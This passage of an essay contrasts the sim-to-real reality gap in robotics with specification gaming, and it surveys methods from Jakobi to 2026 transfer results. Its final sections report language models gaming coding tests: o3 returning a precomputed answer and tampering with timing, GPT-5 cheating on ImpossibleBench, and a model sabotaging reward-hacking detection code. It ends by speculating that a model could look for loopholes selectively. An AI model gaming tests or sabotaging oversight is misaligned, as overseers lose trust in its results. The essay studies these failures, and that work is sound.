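The safety examples resemble the case of Jakobi's robots, but these writers did not take them from his work. Jakobi's name and the phrase "reality gap" do not appear in the body of the first version of the Lehman paper, and the reference lists of the final preprint and the journal version do not include his work. The 2021 copy of Krakovna's list has no entry from his experiments. Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux, who co-wrote the Lehman paper, certainly knew the subject, since they also wrote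 *Crossing the Reality Gap*, which criticises Jakobi's method.

Lehman cites the 1995 paper in his 2019 article on evolution and AI safety, but only in a passage on transfer. His example of reward hacking is Sims's falling creatures, and he discusses distribution shift separately. He comes closest to connecting the two subjects when he suggests that a simulator stands in for reality in the same way that a proxy for fitness stands in for what the researcher cares about but finds harder to measure.

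### Specification gaming or distribution shift?

Two questions help to sort the cases. Did the system do the intended task in training? And did it fail only when conditions changed?

| Case | Did the intended task in training | Failed only when conditions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling creatures | No | No |
| GenProg's empty list | No | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Yes | Yes |
| Jakobi's double-noise light seeker | Yes | Yes |
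| Sims's twitching swimmers | Only by the simulator's physics | They would, in real water |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Only by the simulator's physics | It would, on a real carrier |

The falling creatures and the empty list are clear cases of specification gaming, since neither was ever what its designer wanted. The light seeker reached the lamp in simulation but needed doubled noise to reach the real one, so its failure is mainly distribution shift. The same is true of Thompson's circuit.

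Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem, in which the objective is correct but the system learns a wrong goal that earns the same reward in training. For example, a robot rewarded for reaching its charger might learn to seek bright light if the charger always stood under a lamp. It would then go to the wrong place once someone moved the charger away from the lamp.

The swimmers and the brake are harder to classify because both count as specification gaming if the simulator is part of the specification, and both would also fail under real physics. Krakovna and colleagues include the simulator, since their term "task specification" covers the choice of training environment as well as the reward.

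An evolutionary algorithm receives only a score, which the simulator and the fitness function produce together, and sometimes the two cannot be separated. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their fitness function was the physicists' model of the forces between atoms, so an error in the physics was also an error in the fitness function. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the model scored as having very low energy. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked in turn why the model had allowed it.

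Some recent work also treats the reality gap and specification gaming together. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) trains a simulator by searching for the behaviour that would most expose its errors, and presents the same approach as a remedy for reward hacking. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking to cover exploiting gaps in either the stated requirements or the model of the world. They describe a coding agent that had to speed up a program for storing data. The agent made the program six times faster by having it regenerate the test's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. The requirements did not say that the program must store whatever values it receives, and the test values were unlike those in real use.

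But Krentsel and colleagues also argue that the two gaps are distinct, because closing one does not close the other. More realistic test values would not have added the missing requirement. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly separates four problems in robotics: errors in simulated motion, errors in simulated sensing, gaps in the range of training situations and errors in the definition of success. Each needs a different remedy, so engineers must identify the problem before they change anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists simulator bugs separately from reward hacking.

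Sims's two results show why this matters. With a perfect simulator, the swimmers would have lost their free energy, but the tall creatures would still have scored well by falling over, because real towers also move sideways when they topple. Jakobi's method would not have helped with the tall creatures either, because gravity belongs to the base set and falling works however much the simulator varies around it. Preventing the falling strategy would have required a change to the scoring.

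The broad definition also covers too much. If the training environment is part of the specification, then any difference between training and use is a specification error, and the light seeker counts as specification gaming too. The broad definition is a good reminder that selection can exploit an error anywhere in the process that produces the score. But separating simulator errors from errors in the objective is more useful for deciding what to repair.

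## Simulation-trained robots and test-gaming language models up to 2026

Roboticists kept working on simulator errors after Jakobi, and by 2026 some kinds of robot could learn entirely in simulation and then work in the real world. Errors in the objective have proved harder to remove, and they now appear in language models trained to pass automatic tests.

### Learning where the simulator is wrong

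Jakobi left the builder to decide what to vary. Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux instead had the evolutionary algorithm use a few trials on the real robot to learn where its simulator was inaccurate. They call this the transferability approach. *Crossing the Reality Gap* explains it using a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers determined the robot's gait, and fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds.

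Over ten runs of evolution in simulation alone, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in the simulator but only 411 mm on the real robot. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some gaits must have transferred far better than others. Most of the shortfall came from slipping feet, which the simulator modelled poorly, and from unstable gaits that magnified small errors.

Because only two numbers defined each gait, the group could map nearly all the possibilities. They tried 5,500 gaits on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator, and estimated the rest. The simulated map had four peaks of high fitness, but the real one had only one significant peak, which partly overlapped one of the simulated peaks. Gaits in the overlap covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and in reality. The simulator was therefore accurate for some good gaits, but selection for simulated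 fitness did not favor them over the unrealistic ones.

The transferability approach selects gaits for both distance and how closely the simulator is predicted to match reality. Every 20 generations, the program picks the candidate that differs most from the others, runs it on the real robot and measures how far its path departs from the simulated one. From these trials it learns to predict the match for untried gaits, using the distance covered in simulation, the average height of the body and the final heading. A run of 200 generations needs only about ten real trials.

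Predicting that a simulation won't match reality can be much easier than predicting what the real robot will do. For example, simulated robots often bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, so a program can learn to flag any gait that lifts the body above a certain height as unreliable, without learning any physics.

The gaits found this way went about as far on the real robot as in simulation. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that one solution covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The gaits also beat those evolved directly on the robot in 20 trials and those evolved in simulation and then adjusted on the robot. They fell short of the best possible gait, which covered about 1.5 m. The method avoids gaits that the simulator models inaccurately, even if they would work well in reality.

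### Domain randomisation

Most later work took a route closer to Jakobi's. Domain randomisation means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator so that the result does not depend on any one of them. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a network to locate objects on a table from camera images. They gave every surface random colours and patterns, most of them unlike real materials, and also varied the lights, the camera position and the clutter. Although the network was trained without any real images of the scene, it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot that used two of these networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

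The best-documented early test on a difficult control task is *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), by a team at OpenAI. A robot hand with five fingers had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over a target or reached 50 targets. The team randomised the simulated physics and the sensor noise, and added rough versions of effects that the simulator left out. Then they removed these one group at a time and ran each resulting controller ten times on the real hand:

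| Training | Median targets reached on the real hand |
|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 13 |
| No sensor noise | 8.5 |
| No randomised physics | 2 |
| No added unmodelled effects | 2 |
| No randomisation at all | 0 |

Jakobi never ran this comparison. Here the robot hand could do the task when its training simulation was varied, but almost never otherwise. A reality gap remained, since the fully randomised controller reached a median of 50 targets in simulation but between 1 and 50 in real trials.

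Randomisation also made training longer. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience in the plain simulator, or 1.5 hours of computing, and about a hundred years in the randomised one, or 50 hours of computing. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, found a benefit that partly offsets such increases in training time. Simulated walking robots evolved with random variation often did better than those evolved without it, even when the variation was switched off. Carvalho and Nolfi did not test the robots in hardware.

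The hand also could not turn a sphere more than a few times in a row. The team suggested that this might be because they had not randomised anything related to rolling, or because rolling objects are more sensitive to small imperfections in the hand, such as screw holes.

Domain randomisation closely resembles Jakobi's method. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces it to his papers of 1995 and 1997 and rejects the common belief that it began with deep learning. The paper adds that recent methods, unlike the early ones, change the simulator's own parameters. This difference holds for the 1995 experiments, which added noise to sensors and motors, but in 1997 Jakobi already varied corridor widths and sensor responses from trial to trial. Changing the parameters once per trial is still the most common practice, although Muratore and colleagues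 say it has no rigorous theoretical justification.

Jakobi mainly wanted controllers that would work whatever the variation, whereas the OpenAI controller seems to have used its memory to adjust to the particular conditions it was in. After five seconds with a block, its internal state indicated with 80 percent accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. Controllers without memory reached a median of only 3 or 3.5 targets.

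Judging by the citations, the revival did not begin with Jakobi's papers. Neither Tobin and colleagues' first paper nor the robot-hand paper cites him. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), a second paper by Tobin and others, credits his envelope-of-noise hypothesis as an early use of the idea.

### Which robot skills transfer in 2026

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews what these methods have achieved. Robots trained in simulation include four-legged ones that walk over rough ground, two-legged ones that walk, and drones that have beaten human champions at racing. The remaining difficulties are mostly in simulating realistic images and the physics of touch, such as friction, slipping and soft materials. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) likewise finds that simulation has transformed legged walking, but that handling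 objects within a robot's grasp is still a challenge.

The clearest recent measurements come from Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*. They trained controllers for a robot arm with a wrist-mounted camera entirely in randomised simulation. The three tasks were picking up a cube, pushing a T-shaped block into position, and inserting a square peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. They compared their method with distillation, a common alternative in which a "teacher" learns the task using exact object positions from the simulator and a camera-based "student" learns to copy it.

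Other 2026 papers report both better and worse transfer. *DEXTERA* (2026) includes a student controller that had to close a laptop. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) tested a flexible arm that bends along its length, and *Zero-HLM* (2026) a humanoid that has to move around and handle objects. These are the success rates in percent:

| Source | Task and method | Simulated | Real |
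|---|---|---|---|
| Marangola and colleagues | Cube, direct training | 99.7 | 100 |
| Marangola and colleagues | T-shaped block, direct training | 99.3 | 76.7 |
| Marangola and colleagues | T-shaped block, distillation | 93.6 | 30.0 |
| Marangola and colleagues | Peg, direct training | 82.3 | 66.7 |
| Marangola and colleagues | Peg, distillation | 78.5 | 23.3 |
| *DEXTERA* | Closing a laptop, distillation | 96 | 30 |
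| *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* | Grasping with a flexible arm | 73 | 76 |
| *Zero-HLM* | Humanoid task, simulated training data | 39 | 35 |

The real-world results come from few trials, 20 or 30 for each controller in Marangola and colleagues' experiments and 21 for the flexible arm. Marangola and colleagues also trained each method three times and reported only the controller that did best on the real robot, so a typical controller would probably do somewhat worse.

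A robot can have a small reality gap and still perform poorly. The humanoid succeeds at nearly the same rate in simulation and in reality, but it fails most of the time in both. Controllers with similarly high simulated scores can also perform very differently on real hardware. *HANDFUL* (2026) tested nine grasping controllers that averaged 94.7 percent in simulation with little spread, but their success on the real hand varied widely.

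Simulation ranks controllers correctly in some experiments but not in others. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every controller scored 9 to 31 percentage points higher in simulation than on the real robot, but comparisons between controllers carried over. In *Zero-HLM*, a controller trained on real data beat another controller on the real robot, 40 percent to 35 percent, but lost to it in simulation, 31 percent to 39 percent.

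Adding some real data to simulated training data still helps. In *DEXTERA*, three kinds of controller trained only on simulated data averaged between 16 and 37 percent on real robots. They averaged between 56 and 68 percent when the training also included a limited number of real demonstrations.

Simulator exploits also persist. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, started with controllers that had learned from real demonstrations and tried to improve them in simulation. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot hand that was supposed to push a ball learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, using contact physics that existed only in the simulator. This behaviour, which Yu and colleagues call reward hacking, scored highly in simulation but was unsafe on the real robot.

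Their remedy was to restrict training in simulation to actions that the original controller could already produce, with only small corrections. Average success on eight real tasks rose from 37.8 to 89.9 percent. Like the transferability approach, this method uses real experience to keep the search where the simulator can be trusted, and it has the same limitation. A controller that had learned to grasp cups could not learn to pinch a carrot, because none of its actions resembled a pinch.

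### Language models that game their tests

Companies also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, especially coding. The model writes or edits a program and is rewarded when the program passes automatic tests. GenProg's repairs were scored in much the same way, and language models have since failed in similar ways.

In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described tests of OpenAI's o3 model on two collections of tasks. The model exploited the scoring in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, which consists of AI research problems such as making a program faster, and in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broader collection of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because o3 could read the full scoring code in RE-Bench but generally not in HCAST. In one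 run, o3 found the answer the scoring program had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timing.

METR then asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched what the user wanted, and its answer was no each time. The comparison with Jakobi's robots fails here because the light seeker's small network had no information about its designers' intention beyond the score, while o3 produced the exploit even though it could describe the intention correctly.

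It is often hard to tell whether a model has cheated or solved the problem in an unusual way. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this difficulty in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so the pass rate measured cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time on one version of the benchmark. Hiding the tests from the models reduced cheating to nearly zero.

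For the Anthropic paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew it could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

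One remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 percent of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers had supplied the cheating methods and chosen vulnerable tasks, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary models misbehave. The o3 and GPT-5 figures are from 2025, and newer models have replaced those two.

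### Would varying the tests help?

Evolution and reinforcement learning both find whatever raises the score, including shortcuts the evaluator forgot to exclude. Jakobi made the unwanted shortcuts unreliable, and test writers can do the same. If a coding task always uses the same ten inputs, a program can get full marks by storing the ten correct answers. Stored answers no longer help if the tests draw new inputs each time.

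How well this works depends on how many versions of the test an exploit can pass. If it passes a fraction p of all possible versions, its chance of passing n versions drawn at random is

$$P = p^n$$

An exploit that works in half the versions of a test passes ten versions drawn at random about one time in a thousand. But an exploit that works in every version always passes, however many the tester draws. GenProg's empty list was one of these, because an empty list counts as sorted whatever the input. Catching it requires changing the standard itself, by also checking that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

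Random variation should therefore help against memorised answers, predictable test data and dependence on one file layout or question wording. It would have defeated the storage program described by Krentsel and colleagues, which relied on predictable test values. It cannot make up for a requirement missing from every version of the test. If a grader scores confident answers above correct ones, rewording the questions will not correct that bias, and adding graders helps only if they do not share it.

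Robot builders have two advantages here. They can use physics to draw up a fairly good list of what to vary, including friction, mass, delays and lighting, though the sphere shows that such a list can have gaps. They can also run the robot and see whether the peg goes into the hole. That check doesn't depend on the simulator, so a simulator error can't hide the failure.

Some of the work language models do can be checked just as independently. A developer can run a program on new data, and a proof checker can verify each step of a proof, although someone still has to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted. But for advice or a report on an unsettled question, the only available check may be the judgment of another person or model. If that reviewer has the same blind spot as the grader used in training, the reviewer will accept the same bad answers.

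A capable model might also get around the variation, a risk Jakobi accepted for his controllers. The OpenAI hand's memory shows that a network can identify which version of a simulator it is in, and a language model that can read its test files has much more information. If only some versions of a test have a loophole, training could produce a model that looks for the loophole first and does the work only when it finds none. Such a model would score well on every version, and its results on the sound tests would not reveal what it does on the others.
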